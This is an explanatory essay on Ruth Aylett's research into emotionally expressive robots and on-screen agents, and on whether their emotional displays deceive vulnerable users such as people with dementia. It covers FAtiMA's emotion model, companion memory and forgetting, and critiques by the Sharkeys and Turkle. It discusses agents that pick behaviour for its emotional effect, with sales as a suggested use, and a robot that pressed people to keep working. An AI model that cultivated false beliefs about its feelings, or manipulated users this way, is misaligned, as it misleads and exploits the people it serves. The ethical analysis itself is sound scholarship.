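# Ruth Aylett on emotionally expressive robots and deception

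## What does it mean for a robot to show emotion, and how did Aylett come to the question?

Social robots interact with people through speech, gesture, facial expression or similar signals. Many smile, hang their heads or speak in a cheerful voice, and people read these signals as emotion. Such signals are emotional displays, whether or not the robot feels anything. Ruth Aylett, professor emeritus of computer science at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, has spent much of her career building robots and on-screen characters that produce emotional displays. She has also written, mostly with co-authors, about whether these displays deceive people. The question is most pressing for companion robots, which are social robots meant to offer company over a long period.

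In Holyrood's *Ruth Aylett*, a biographical note in her own words, Aylett says she has worked in AI and robotics for more than 35 years, with recent work on social robotics and the ethics of AI systems in public use. She moved to Heriot-Watt in 2004 from the University of Salford, where she was professor of intelligent virtual environments. The New Real's profile, *Ruth Aylett*, lists her part in two European projects, LIREC on long-term companions and EMOTE on a robot tutor. Her later work includes a project on autism, a book for general readers, a reminiscence app called AMPER and a 2023 position paper on deception whose first author is Matthew P. Aylett.

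### Detecting, modelling and feeling

Aylett's field is affective computing, which covers systems that detect, model or display emotion. People often confuse these tasks with each other and with having feelings. LIREC (Living with Robots and Interactive Companions) is a useful example for distinguishing them because different universities built the different parts.

The LIREC project ran from 2008 to 2012 with ten partners in seven countries, according to *The LIREC Project (2008-2012)* on Ana Paiva's website. Queen Mary, University of London led it, and the European Union contributed €8.2 million, according to CORDIS's *EU project to bridge emotional gap between robots and humans*. The partners began with the complaint that researchers mostly tested companions in first encounters, when much of people's response still comes from novelty, and they wanted to know what happens after that.

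In FoAM's *Exploring and Designing our Future Robot Companions*, the transcript of a film about the project, the researchers describe their own parts of the work. Peter McOwan of Queen Mary explains that his group built the emotion tracker by training software on many example faces until it could tell whether a person was smiling or looked surprised. This is detection, in which the software receives a picture and returns a label for an expression. The label describes the user, not the robot, and it can be wrong, since the user may be smiling out of politeness.

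Paiva's group in Portugal modelled emotion with what the partners called the agent mind, a program that keeps track of emotional states and uses them to choose behaviour. Krzysztof Tchoń's group built a turtle-like head, EMYS, to display the emotions. Its face has far fewer moving parts than a human one, and the first expressions were rather simple, so Paiva's team borrowed from Disney, cartoons and *The Muppet Show*. Paiva thought the new expressions "a lot more alive". The improvement came from animation technique and required no change to the agent mind.

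Feeling an emotion is different from showing one. Rosalind Picard, who coined the term "affective computing", says in HRI Podcast's *The Sad Robot* (2022) that bodily changes can affect people without their noticing, but that when we talk about what someone feels, we generally mean conscious, subjective experience. Amanda Sharkey, one of the main critics of emotionally expressive robots, similarly distinguishes pain from nociception, the body's response to harmful stimuli, in *Could a robot feel pain?* (2024). A robot could, for example, pull its arm away from a flame without feeling pain.

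Not everyone thinks the line between showing emotion and having it will hold for every possible machine. A guest on HRI Podcast's *Emotions And Consciousness In Robots* (2022) defends functionalism, the view that thoughts and feelings arise from the brain's information processing, which in principle allows for a machine that feels. The roboticist Alan Winfield long held that making robots behave as if they have feelings is easy, but making robots that have them is a very different matter. In Robohub's *Your robot doggie could really be pleased to see you* (2014), he admits to doubts about this, partly because nobody can say precisely what feelings are. These arguments concern what a machine might be, and give no reason to think that EMYS was ever happy. But the vocabulary makes it easy to confuse showing an emotion with having one. Paiva, describing the agent mind in the film, uses the phrase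 "when the agent gets sad" to refer to a state of a program.

### From an event to a face

That program, FAtiMA, began in software for children. Mascarenhas, Guimaraes and colleagues (2021), who describe a later toolkit version, trace its architecture to FearNot!, which helps children deal with bullying through role-play with virtual characters. The purpose was to create characters that evoke empathy in the children.

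*If I were you* (Aylett and Louchart, 2008) explains that FAtiMA implements cognitive appraisal, the theory that people continually assess what happens around them for its significance to their own goals. It uses a scheme by Ortony, Clore and Collins, who distinguished 22 emotions and tied each to a type of appraisal rule. When an event occurs, a fast "reactive" layer applies the rules and generates emotions of certain intensities. The program stores the event and the emotional information in an autobiographical memory. If several actions are possible, the program selects the one with the highest emotional intensity, so a character whose distress is high may cry.

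A slower layer handles planning. It attaches hope and fear to each intention, depending on how important the goal is and how likely success looks, and updates both as planning proceeds. It can also deal with an emotion by adjusting the character's internal state. An insulted character may plan to throw a punch or dismiss the insult as the raving of a crazy person.

The following example uses invented numbers and a much simpler scheme than FAtiMA. It is closer to the one in *GAMYGDALA* (Popescu, Broekens and van Someren, 2013), where a developer defines goals for game characters and notes how each event affects those goals. Suppose a programmer gives an office robot two goals, "be useful to people here" with importance 0.8 and "keep the battery charged" with importance 0.3.

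1. **Event.** Amy, who works in the office, says "thank you". Speech software turns this into the entry "Amy thanks robot".
2. **Appraisal.** The programmer's table scores thanks at +0.5 for usefulness and 0 for the battery. The program computes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.40. The result is positive, so it counts as joy.
3. **Stored value.** The joy variable stood at 0.10 and now stands at 0.50. The memory gains an entry for the event with a strength of 0.40.
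4. **Expression.** Another rule triggers a smile whenever joy exceeds 0.30, and lifts the corners of the mouth by 20 degrees times the joy value. They rise by 10 degrees.

Amy sees a robot that looks pleased. If the programmer had set the importance of usefulness at 0.2, the same thanks would have brought the "joy" variable only to 0.20, and the face would have stayed still. If the variable were renamed "v7", the arithmetic would be the same and the motors would still turn by 10 degrees. A functionalist can reply that a much richer version of this processing might amount to feeling, but that would be because of the processing, so the label "joy" is not evidence that the robot feels anything.

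Aylett and Louchart then added a second appraisal, which bears more directly on deception. They wanted characters to behave like improvising actors, who try to make a scene interesting while staying in role. From the actions that already suit the character, the program selects the one that would have the greatest emotional impact if it happened to the character itself. For example, it appraises throwing a punch as if the character were receiving one. It uses a copy of the character's emotional state, so that simulating a reaction doesn't change the character's actual emotions.

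In a test of this, 46 people marked or ranked versions of a short scene about explorers in an Egyptian pyramid. The story from the original FAtiMA had the lowest average mark and also came last in an overall ranking by 15 people. The evidence is thin, because there was only one scene, the threshold for significance was a lenient 0.1, and the paper prints the ranking's p-value as 0.00061 next to a percentage that implies 0.0061. Whatever the statistics, the program is clearly designed to select behaviour for its emotional effect on others. Aylett and Louchart suggest that a version able to learn about people by observing them would suit agents in persuasive roles, such as sales.

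### What a companion should remember

In LIREC, the emotion values had another use. Heriot-Watt's main scenario was a "team buddy", a robot that shared a laboratory with a group of researchers. Its personality and some of its memory could move to a wall panel or a phone. Such a robot gathers a lot of information about people. In the film, Aylett worries about it telling one team member something that another had told it in confidence, and asks how to stop it "just blabbing everything it knows to anybody who asks".

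Part of the team's answer was to make the robot forget. Aylett describes a memory that tags each item with the strength of the robot's modelled emotion at the time. Items with strong tags are easier to retrieve, and the rest lose detail. In the invented example, suppose that strengths halve every week and the robot drops anything below 0.08. It would lose Amy's thanks, stored at 0.40, after three weeks, and a quarrel stored at 0.67 after four. Aylett says that forgetting keeps the robot from running out of memory and prevents it from passing on what it has forgotten.

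*An Initial Memory Model for Virtual and Robot Companions Supporting Migration* (2009), a paper from the project by Ho, Lim and colleagues, including Aylett, proposes that a companion should remember events that are relevant or significant to itself or to the user. The companion should forget events that are ethically sensitive or of little long-term value by merging them into more general memories. In another of the project's papers, *Forgetting Through Generalisation* (2011), Lim, Aylett and colleagues built a preliminary version of this merging. Their program looks for combinations of features that recur in at least four events. For example, from five matching records of conversation with a user named Amy, it can keep the general lesson that talking to Amy is desirable.

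The project's fullest discussion of ethics is *Advocating an ethical memory model for artificial companions from a human-centred perspective* (Vargas, Fernaeus and colleagues, 2011), with Aylett as the last of seven authors. The paper proposes an ethical memory model and considers what three major ethical theories imply for how a companion's memory is organised. It focuses on devices that record user data on their own and use it in later interactions. Almost any companion worth having would do this, since one that remembered nothing about its user could hardly keep up a relationship. But a companion that remembers a relative's illness in order to ask after them could also mention it to a visitor.

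These ideas can conflict, because emotional tagging preserves emotionally intense memories, and the things people confide are often emotionally intense. A user's account of a bereavement might score high on both significance and sensitivity, so the robot would have reason both to keep it and to forget it. *A Socially-Aware Memory for Companion Agents* (Lim, Aylett and colleagues, 2009) offers a partial solution called "situational forgetting", in which the companion protects privacy by not disclosing sensitive data. Withholding data doesn't delete it, though, so someone with access to the memory itself might still find what the user confided.

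Whether people want a forgetful companion is less certain than the 2011 paper on generalisation suggests. In one study, 64 participants imagined living with a robot for six months and preferred human-like forgetting to permanent memory, even permanent memory that could be reset. In the other, 20 participants watched videos of a user talking to two versions of an on-screen agent, one with selective memory and one that remembered everything. Significantly more of them found the conversation with the selective agent natural. Slightly more liked the agent that remembered everything, but that difference was not significant. Nobody in either study had confided in the robot or agent they were judging. Carsten Zoll, a psychologist on the LIREC project, says in the film that users cared a great deal about controlling their data and did not yet have much trust. *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications*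 (2024) discusses the consequences of long-term memory in newer companions and assistants, which run on large language models.

### A wink, and a book

After LIREC and EMOTE, Aylett led a project at Heriot-Watt in which people read a robot's signals instead of the reverse. The project, SoCoRo (Socially Competent Robots), investigated whether a robot could help autistic adults practise reading social signals. Peter McKenna, the project's psychologist, told The Herald that a human face sends many signals at once, which some autistic adults find overwhelming, and that a robot offers a simplified conversation partner. This was a hypothesis at the time, when the project was little more than a year old.

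Visitors to Glasgow Science Centre also interacted with the robot, Alyx. They offered it food and judged from its expression whether it approved. They read some expressions as the team had intended, but others were ambiguous. For example, people took Alyx's slow wink as a sign of disapproval. Alyx had tasted nothing and had no real opinion of the food, so visitors could only be right or wrong about the message the designers meant its face to convey. That may be enough for a training robot, since the skill to practise is reading the signal.

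In 2021 Aylett and Patricia Vargas, who was first author on the ethical memory paper, published *Living with Robots: What Every Anxious Human Needs to Know*. Noel Sharkey, a critic of companion robots, wrote the foreword. Publishers Weekly summarises Aylett and Vargas's strategy as cutting through fear by understanding what the machines "really are". Schweitzer Online lists the title of Chapter 10 as "Could Robots have Feelings?"

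According to a review by Arriagada Bruneau (2021), Aylett and Vargas reject two common views in a chapter of *Living with Robots*. One is that robots should stay purely rational because emotion only interferes with intelligence. The other is that emotions make us human and should remain ours. Aylett and Vargas argue that neither view fits how emotion and reason interact in people, or what engineers can implement in robots. They then explain what giving a robot emotions means in practice, and the limits of modelling emotion.

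FAtiMA illustrates the reply fairly well, though the review doesn't make this connection. It uses emotion values to choose between actions, guide planning and weight memories, so it would reason worse without them. An engineer can put such values into a machine without diminishing human beings, as long as nobody mistakes the values for feelings. Aylett and Vargas firmly reject that kind of mistake elsewhere in the book. Arriagada Bruneau quotes their warning against attributing "degrees of humanness to such machines that they really do not have", and complains, with some justification, that they assert without argument that machines have no morals.

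### The puzzle

That warning is in tension with the rest of Aylett's work. According to FoAM's notes on LIREC, an agent must express emotions for people to form an empathic relation with it. An emotional display is useful because people read it as a sign of feeling, so if the machine has no feelings, anyone who takes the display literally is mistaken.

To deceive someone, in the ordinary sense, is to act with the intention of creating a false belief. The visitors who misread Alyx's wink were mistaken, but they were not deceived in this sense, because nobody had set out to mislead them. Writers on robots also use the term "emotional deception" for a user's false belief, caused by a machine's emotional display, that the machine has feelings or cares. This kind of deception may or may not be intended. For example, Amy may come to believe that the office robot is fond of her, although the robot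 has no intentions and its programmer only wanted it to be pleasant to work with.

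## Does Aylett think that a robot's emotional display deceives?

Ruth Aylett's fullest published answer, "Possibly but not necessarily", comes from *Embodied Conversational Agents* (2023), a short position paper she wrote with Matthew P. Aylett, Lim, Pappa, Wilson and Parra. The paper discusses the character in AMPER, an app that helps people with Alzheimer's disease to reminisce with a carer. The character is an embodied conversational agent, meaning it has a visible body, usually on a screen, and talks with the user. The paper doesn't discuss a robot that any of the six built, so applying its argument to robots is an inference.

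The researchers wanted the character to look and respond like a human, ask open-ended questions and give positive feedback. They worried that these features might deceive vulnerable people into trusting the character with cherished memories.

### An exercise counsellor and a warning

Bickmore, Schulman and Yin (2009), in *Engagement vs. Deceit*, described an on-screen exercise counsellor that talked with users daily and told them stories to keep them interested. In a randomised experiment, some users heard the stories as the counsellor's own history and others heard them as things that had happened to humans it knew. *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?*, a later paper on the same question, reports that people who heard the first-person stories enjoyed them more and were more likely to talk to the counsellor. The groups did not differ significantly in how dishonest they felt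 the counsellor was.

This is reassuring about how users feel, but it is weak evidence about whether they are deceived, because someone who is fully deceived doesn't feel deceived. A user who is knowingly pretending and a user who believes everything the counsellor says could both give it a low score for dishonesty. Both versions were also fictions, since the counsellor never knew any humans either.

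Malcolm Fisk took a much darker view in an address to an ethics forum at IROS 2022, a robotics conference. In the passage that *Embodied Conversational Agents* quotes, Fisk says that robots can only imitate feelings, and that any companionship a person in care imagines with one can "only be founded on deception". But imitation alone doesn't imply deception, since puppets also only imitate feelings and a puppet show doesn't deceive its audience. Fisk's argument also requires that the person believe the imitation. That may be a fair assumption about some of the older people Fisk had in mind, for whom a robot would stand in as companion or carer.

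The six authors concede a lot to Fisk. They reply that AMPER serves a specific need, whereas artificial companions seek an emotional relationship whether or not any service requires one. They also cite another 2023 paper, in which Matthew Aylett and three others, not including Ruth Aylett, charge that the companionship model fosters dependence and makes money from users' data. Notably, Ruth Aylett co-wrote this reply after her years on LIREC.

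### The argument

Their case that the character need not deceive can be set out in five steps.

1. An embodied conversational agent is not a social actor. It is a depiction of one, as a puppet is a depiction of a person.
2. People can respond to a depiction as if it were real while knowing that it is not. They do this with plays, novels and films.
3. Context decides whether the fiction is acceptable. It is one thing to hire an actor for a play and another to have the actor pose as someone's close friend at an actual party.
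4. Where the context makes the fiction clear, people can trust a character as they trust an artist, for being consistent, appropriate and enjoyable. They don't have to take what it presents as literal truth.
5. So a user can have a trusting relationship with a character that they know to be artificial, and the trust need not rest on a false belief.

The idea of a depiction comes from Clark and Fischer (2023), who wanted to explain in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* why people chat with robots they know to be machines. They argue that people keep track of two layers. When the robot Asimo kicks a ball to a man called Ben, in the first layer a machine moves a foot-shaped part and propels the ball. In the second, imagined layer, a character called Asimo kicks the ball to Ben. Ben engages with the character while remaining aware of the machine. Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo seem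 to do the same with emotions. They wrote on a forum that Aibo got "angry" and that they cared about it, yet 75% of their postings also contained words like "battery", "toy" or "computer".

An older theory, associated with Clifford Nass, holds that people respond socially to computers automatically and unconsciously. If so, nobody is willingly suspending disbelief. Clark and Fischer reply that people's responses vary too much to be automatic. In one study, 97% of participants returned a robot's greeting and its offer of a handshake, but only 78% of people greeted back in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and only 40% did so when the robot was a wheelchair. However, we can infer little about what people believe from whether they return a greeting.

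Asking them directly doesn't settle it either. Clark and Fischer discuss a study in which 90 participants aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie and then answered questions about it. Of these, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell Robovie. Clark and Fischer think the name was ambiguous, so participants had the character in mind for one question and the machine for the other. That may be right, but a child who believed that the machine had feelings and was for sale would have given the same two answers. We can't tell from the figures whether the participants were pretending or believed what they said, and the 2023 argument depends on pretence. Stanford University's *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* calls the depiction view controversial. The journal published the argument with commentaries from dozens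 of researchers, some of whom doubted that people treat a robot as a depiction while they are interacting with it.

The theatre also differs from the app. The six authors' main examples are fictions that people watch from outside, but Clark and Fischer group robots with dolls and ventriloquists' dummies. The audience at *Hamlet* imagines being in Denmark, invisible and unable to intervene, whereas people talking to a dummy imagine that the character has come into their own world. No stage or curtain marks off this second kind of fiction, so the context gives people fewer signs that it is fiction.

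This is true of AMPER's character and even more so of a robot, which isn't confined to a screen. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people gave a physically present robot more personal space than an on-screen agent, complied with it more and felt sorrier for it when it was in distress. The five steps are fairly easy to restate for robots, but step 3 then needs more proof.

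### Four questions

The first of the authors' four questions about AMPER is whether they are deceiving people into a trusting relationship. They answer, "Possibly but not necessarily." The argument shows only that trust without false belief is possible. Whether a particular user has that kind of trust is an empirical question, which they intend to investigate as they test the app. They note that standard questionnaires on trust in computers leave out make-believe, so a user who is happily pretending has no way to report it.

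They say they should not use the character to encourage people to disclose sensitive information, but they accept that people may disclose it anyway and that the project must then treat it responsibly. I don't think this quite describes the app, which is meant to draw out personal memories and whose character gives positive feedback to keep the user talking. For many people, the cherished memories will also be the sensitive ones.

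The authors say they should "absolutely" take users' vulnerability into account, because belief and suspension of disbelief may be significantly different in vulnerable groups. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because Step 2 relies on what ordinary audiences can do, and the authors allow that this may not hold for the people the app is for.

Finally, they say that if this is a deception, it matters even when the outcome is good. They separate the app, whose purpose the project explains to users and carers, from the character, which is "a human-like fiction" that may be acceptable and even desirable. AMPER follows the British Psychological Society's ethics code, but they note that the code deals with giving people false information for an experiment. It wasn't written for systems that seem alive but aren't.

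They also accept limits on the design. The character will have no invented life story, although Bickmore's results suggest that one would make it more engaging. Its stories will instead draw on the memories of the user and the user's generation. The team will not offer the character as a companion and will monitor how the fiction affects users and their trust.

### The wedding

In an invented case that stays within those limits, Jean, who has dementia, is sitting with her daughter and a tablet. The character on the screen smiles and tells Jean that it would love to hear about her wedding. It hasn't claimed a past or offered friendship, but the sentence is an emotional display, and taken literally it is false, because the program wouldn't love anything.

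Suppose Jean's daughter has explained that the character is a computer program. Jean may then take "I'd love to hear about it" as an invitation to talk, as she would from a polite stranger. People often say this out of courtesy, and few listeners take it as a report of feeling. If Jean takes it this way, she has no false belief and the argument works. But she might know that the character is a program and still think that it wants to hear her story, since her daughter hasn't told her that it has no feelings.

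The tablet and the daughter's introduction suggest that the conversation is a fiction, but the wedding really happened and Jean will try to describe it truthfully. People watching *Hamlet* don't tell the prince about their own marriages. Only one side of this conversation is make-believe, which makes it uncomfortably similar to the authors' own example of the actor who poses as a friend.

The hardest problem is whether Jean's knowledge lasts. A theatregoer absorbed in a play can remember at any moment that it is a play, but Jean may have forgotten her daughter's explanation by the next afternoon, or by the end of the story. She could then treat the robot's words as make-believe one day and form a false belief from the same words the next. The paper does say that users may shift between believing and pretending over time, but the only response it suggests is monitoring. A carer can remind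 Jean, and AMPER is meant for use with one, but nobody can remind her if a robot keeps her company while her daughter is at work.

If Jean comes to believe that the character is fond of her, perhaps nobody intended this. In that case nobody has deceived her in the ordinary sense of the word, though the Sharkeys hold that deception needs no intention. Either way, she has the false belief that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

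### A toy that answers back

*Embodied Conversational Agents* also argues that we don't think we are deceiving a child when we give them a soft toy, and that we aren't horrified when the child talks to it. This is true, and it shows that treating an object as a social being can be harmless.

But a soft toy does not answer back, so the child has to make up both sides of the conversation. Clark and Fischer note that by the age of three or four, children at play switch between speaking in role and giving stage directions, such as "Pretend I'm a witch". A child who gives stage directions has some grasp that this is a game, because the child is running it. Jean isn't running hers, since somebody else designed what the character says, and the character prompts her and praises her for continuing.

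A ventriloquist's dummy is a closer comparison. On television in 1964, Edgar Bergen's dummy, Charlie McCarthy, asked Bergen's daughter Candice to go dancing, and she said it was a great idea. She was not deceived even though the dummy answered back, so answering back does not in itself ruin the pretence. But Candice knew her father was working the dummy. Clark and Fischer say that the controls of social robots are hidden, which makes it harder to identify who is responsible for them. People sometimes suspect that a hidden person is operating the robot, and they are often right.

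### Telling people that it is a machine

If innocent trust depends on what users know, the obvious remedy is to tell them, and Aylett and Vargas's *Living with Robots* points in this direction. According to Arriagada Bruneau, they present robots as merely human artefacts without morals, and object that talk of robots having rights or morals shifts responsibility from the makers to the machine. One can extend this argument to emotional displays. The character can't be sincere or insincere with Jean, so its designers are responsible for what she comes to believe.

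The fourth of the Principles of Robotics, which experts convened by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council drew up in 2010, is similar. Under this principle, robots are manufactured artefacts that should not be designed deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent. This doesn't forbid emotional displays. A character that helps Jean reminisce is not obviously exploiting her, but its machine nature would still have to be transparent to her, which is difficult because she forgets.

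In the European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

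The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered. Providers must adapt the notice if children, older people or people with disabilities are likely to use the system, and a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. For voice systems, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, with periodic reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. No notice is required where the artificial nature of the interaction is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person.

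The duty does not fully address emotional deception. The notice must tell people that the other party is artificial and non-human, but the guidelines do not list a statement that the system has no feelings among its required contents. "You are interacting with an AI system" could appear directly above "I would love to hear about your wedding". If Jean thinks that an AI can love hearing about things, the notice would not correct that belief. Repeating the notice would help people who forget it, but it would also interrupt the make-believe, and the Commission warns that people may stop noticing such notices.

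Berzuk and colleagues, who work in computer science and law at the University of Manitoba, doubt that information is enough even for users who remember it. They start from informed consent, which requires people to understand what they are told, not just hear it. They think robots trigger social instincts, possibly biological ones, so people are not aware at every level that they are dealing with a machine. They don't claim that people mistake robots for living things.

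One of their examples is an experiment in which people did menial tasks after being told they could quit at any time. A robot urged them to continue whenever they tried to stop, and almost half obeyed. The experiment is good evidence that people may not act on what they know. It is weak evidence of emotional deception, though, since some participants regarded the robot as a rigid machine and said they obeyed because it could not respond to anything new.

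The 2023 paper uses films to show that people can treat something as real without believing that it is. Berzuk and colleagues also compare robots with films, but they draw a different lesson. They observe that people form one-sided relationships with film characters who they know do not exist, and suggest that well-informed robot users may be unable to resist doing the same. Both points can be true. Jean's knowledge might protect her from a false belief and still leave her attached to the character, or feeling that she ought to keep talking to it, and an argument about deception doesn't cover those effects.

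Berzuk and colleagues recommend that designers reduce the mismatch between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, and that they protect users' ability to make their own decisions. They accept that social robots will always involve some mismatch. Part of the mismatch in Jean's case would be easy to remove. The character could ask "Would you like to tell me about your wedding?", which invites the same story without claiming to love anything, although its smile would still suggest an interest that the program does not have.

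## What do the Sharkeys and Turkle object to, and how far do they disagree with Aylett?

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), Amanda and Noel Sharkey, both of the University of Sheffield, argue that we should judge deception by what the user ends up believing. They say deception has occurred whenever someone comes to believe that a social robot has emotions and cares about them, "even if no-one explicitly intended that belief". By this standard, Jean could have been deceived even if nobody meant to mislead her.

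There appears to be no published exchange on deception between Aylett and either the Sharkeys or Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who makes a different objection, so readers have to infer the disagreement from their separate writings. Noel Sharkey's foreword to Aylett and Vargas's *Living with Robots* is not evidence that he agrees with Aylett about deception, because the book came out two years before the position paper on the subject.

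### Deception without a deceiver

The Sharkeys argue mainly against Sorell and Draper, two ethicists who define deception as the intentional creation of a false belief. Sorell and Draper discuss Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use as therapy for older people. They think Paro involves no deception because it can comfort people without anyone trying to convince them it is a real seal. The Sharkeys accept that the manufacturers only wanted to remind people of a pet and relieve their stress. But Paro gives some people the illusion that it can think or feel, which the Sharkeys call deception.

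They support this with cases where nobody intends to deceive. The viceroy butterfly is edible, but it has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible. Some carers give ordinary toy dolls to people with dementia to prompt memories and conversation. Many of these people come to believe the doll is a real baby, and some give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

These cases show that false beliefs can arise without anyone intending them, but whether to call them all deceptions is partly a choice of words. The butterfly is a better example than the doll because its markings persist by fooling birds, whereas fooling people with dementia isn't why toy makers keep making dolls. Commercial robots could resemble either one. If robots that seem to care sell better, companies will make more of them, and the misleading feature will spread because it misleads, even if no designer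 planned it.

The Sharkeys don't think that deception is always wrong, so the choice of word matters less than it might seem. The philosopher Robert Sparrow condemns all imaginary relationships with robots because he thinks we have a duty to see the world as it is. Sorell and Draper object only when the deceiver is manipulating someone for selfish ends. The Sharkeys reject both tests and ask whether the deception harms individuals or society. An audience that enjoys a robot show as it would a magic show, knowing that there is a trick, isn't harmed. The Sharkeys think very young children and older people with cognitive limitations are less likely to enjoy a show in this way.

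### The harms, and who should prevent them

Some harms come from believing that a robot cares. Children might get used to a companion that always agrees with them, and miss out on the give and take of friendship. Older people might neglect other relationships, or confide in the robot without realising who else can learn what they said. A company could exploit a child's affection for a robot to sell things.

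Other harms come from overestimating what a robot understands. A robot looking after a child would need to distinguish between a child picking up scissors for a craft project and one about to poke them into a toaster. Programmers can't anticipate every such case, but people impressed by the robot's manner may put it in charge anyway.

The Sharkeys admit that the risks to children are partly speculative. For babies, they rely on reports from Romanian orphanages and on Harlow's experiments, in which young monkeys had only wire or cloth "mothers" for company. This is strong evidence that a lack of living company does terrible damage, but not that a robot's emotional display makes the damage worse, since a machine that displayed no emotion could leave a baby just as alone.

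The display may do more harm through its effect on other adults. The Sharkeys warn that relatives and care providers may think a robot is meeting an older person's social needs, and so spend less time with them. The older person then suffers because of someone else's false belief. Jean could know exactly what a robot is and still get fewer visits because her family thinks it keeps her company.

The Sharkeys hold that a robot can't be responsible for deception, because it does only what people have programmed or trained it to do. Users contribute by reading feelings into machines, though they may not have much choice. Developers and sellers bear some responsibility if they should have foreseen a harmful deception, and more if they encourage it. One of the Sharkeys' examples is the marketing of Cozmo, a small robot, as having "real emotions".

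The Sharkeys' main proposal is that manufacturers should have to show, as with new medicines, that a robot does not cause psychological harm or infringe human rights. Sensitive uses, such as those involving babies, young children or vulnerable older people, could be prohibited by default until there is convincing evidence of benefit. A quality mark could show that a robot had passed a set of ethical checks. The Sharkeys also suggest limits on exaggerated advertising, and laws to stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to influence what they buy.

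The comparison with medicines is hard to apply to babies. The Sharkeys themselves say that experiments that risk harming babies' attachments would be unethical, so researchers could never gather the evidence needed to allow long-term robot care of babies, and the prohibition would be permanent. The Sharkeys might well welcome that. The proposal is more practical for older people, because researchers can run trials with them.

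The Sharkeys have less faith than Aylett in telling users the truth. Another writer, Scheutz, suggested that the law should make robots continually remind people that robots are machines without emotions. The Sharkeys reply that people might become attached anyway, and that the reminders could spoil the comfort a robot pet gives.

### Care homes and classrooms

In an earlier paper, *Granny and the robots* (2012), the Sharkeys list six concerns about robots in elder care, only one of which is about deception.

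1. **Human contact.** A machine that feeds someone with a spoon also removes a chance for conversation.
2. **Objectification and loss of control.** Staff might use a robot to lift people without consulting them.
3. **Privacy.** An operator could steer a robot's camera around a flat before its owner is dressed.
4. **Liberty.** A robot that prevents accidents could end up keeping someone in their home.
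5. **Deception and infantilisation.** People might take a robot pet for something they can have a relationship with, or feel that others are treating them like children.
6. **Control over the robot.** Someone has to decide which orders a robot should obey, for example if a confused person asks it to throw them off a balcony.

On deception itself, the Sharkeys are surprisingly close to Aylett. They say that calling robot companions unethical because they depend on deception "oversimplifies the issue". Older people may be choosing a "willing suspension of disbelief", and may enjoy acting as if a robot understood them while knowing that it is a machine. Some benefits don't require any illusion. One 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he encountered a robot dog, because it gave them something to talk about. The Sharkeys published this defence eleven years before Aylett and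 her co-authors made theirs.

Amanda Sharkey (2016) applies similar concerns to schools in *Should we welcome robot teachers?*, and reaches a different verdict for each of four roles.

| Role | Example | Concern about attachment or deception | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom teacher | Saya, a remote-controlled humanoid that can say "Be quiet!" with an angry face | Children may lose the security of an attachment to a teacher, or adopt a machine's apparent values | Not a goal worth pursuing |
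| Companion and peer | Robovie, which told children "secrets", such as that it liked their teacher, if they spent time with it | Children may think that it cares about them, and prefer it to less predictable classmates | A cautious welcome at best |
| Companion in need of care | A small robot that made mistakes, so that children aged 3 to 6 could teach it English verbs | A robot that seems vulnerable is particularly hard to resist | A cautious welcome, though teaching the robot is a promising idea |
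| Telepresence teacher | EngKey, through which teachers in the Philippines taught pupils in South Korea | The robot may complicate children's relationship with the distant teacher | Acceptable where it offers teaching that pupils could not otherwise get |

Amanda Sharkey also rejects the comparison with soft toys that Aylett and her co-authors later used, because a robot's lifelike behaviour may leave children unsure whether it can return their affection. She adds that a child who thought a robot was a friend might be hurt to realise that it would act just as friendly towards the next child, and might trust friendships less as a result. This is plausible, but she cites no study in which it happened.

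### A listener who understands nothing

Turkle's objection doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. In the London Review of Books (2006), Turkle describes a sad woman sitting with Paro in a nursing home outside Boston. The woman's son had broken off his relationship with her. Later tellings involve a bereaved woman. Michigan Public (2015) quotes Turkle on a woman whose son had died and who began telling her story to a robot. In the TED talk that Digitalcast transcribes, a woman who had lost a child talks to a robot seal that seems to look into her eyes. These may be different women, or the story may have changed.

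The behaviour of the people in the room disturbed Turkle. In The Humanist's *Paro the Robotic Seal*, she recalls that the woman was surrounded by people who could have understood her story, but "we were kind of applauding and stepping back" while the woman connected with a machine that understood nothing.

The underlying argument is that a machine can only perform understanding of a loss, because real understanding takes some experience of human life. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports that Turkle calls this "pretend empathy", because a chatbot generates its responses from the internet and not from lived experience. In the Scientific American interview *Social Technologies Are Making Us Less Social*, Turkle says that older people deserve to tell their life story "to someone who understands what a life is".

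Telling users the truth does not answer this objection. In the same interview, Turkle describes a woman who said she would be happy with a robot boyfriend. When Turkle pointed out that it would not understand her, the woman replied that she just wanted civility in the house and something to make her feel less alone. She had no false belief to correct. Turkle found this more worrying, because the woman no longer seemed to think that feeling understood required empathy.

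Turkle also claims that people who accept pretend empathy come to expect less of one another. Krasniansky's *Exploring Elder Care Robotics* quotes a man called Tim from Turkle's book *Alone Together*. Tim said that Paro made it much easier to walk out of the door after visiting his mother in her nursing home. Turkle asks whether such "feel-good" moments deceive people into feeling less need to visit. It is a good question, but Tim's remark doesn't answer it, because feeling less guilty when he left might lead him to visit less or might make the visits bearable enough to continue.

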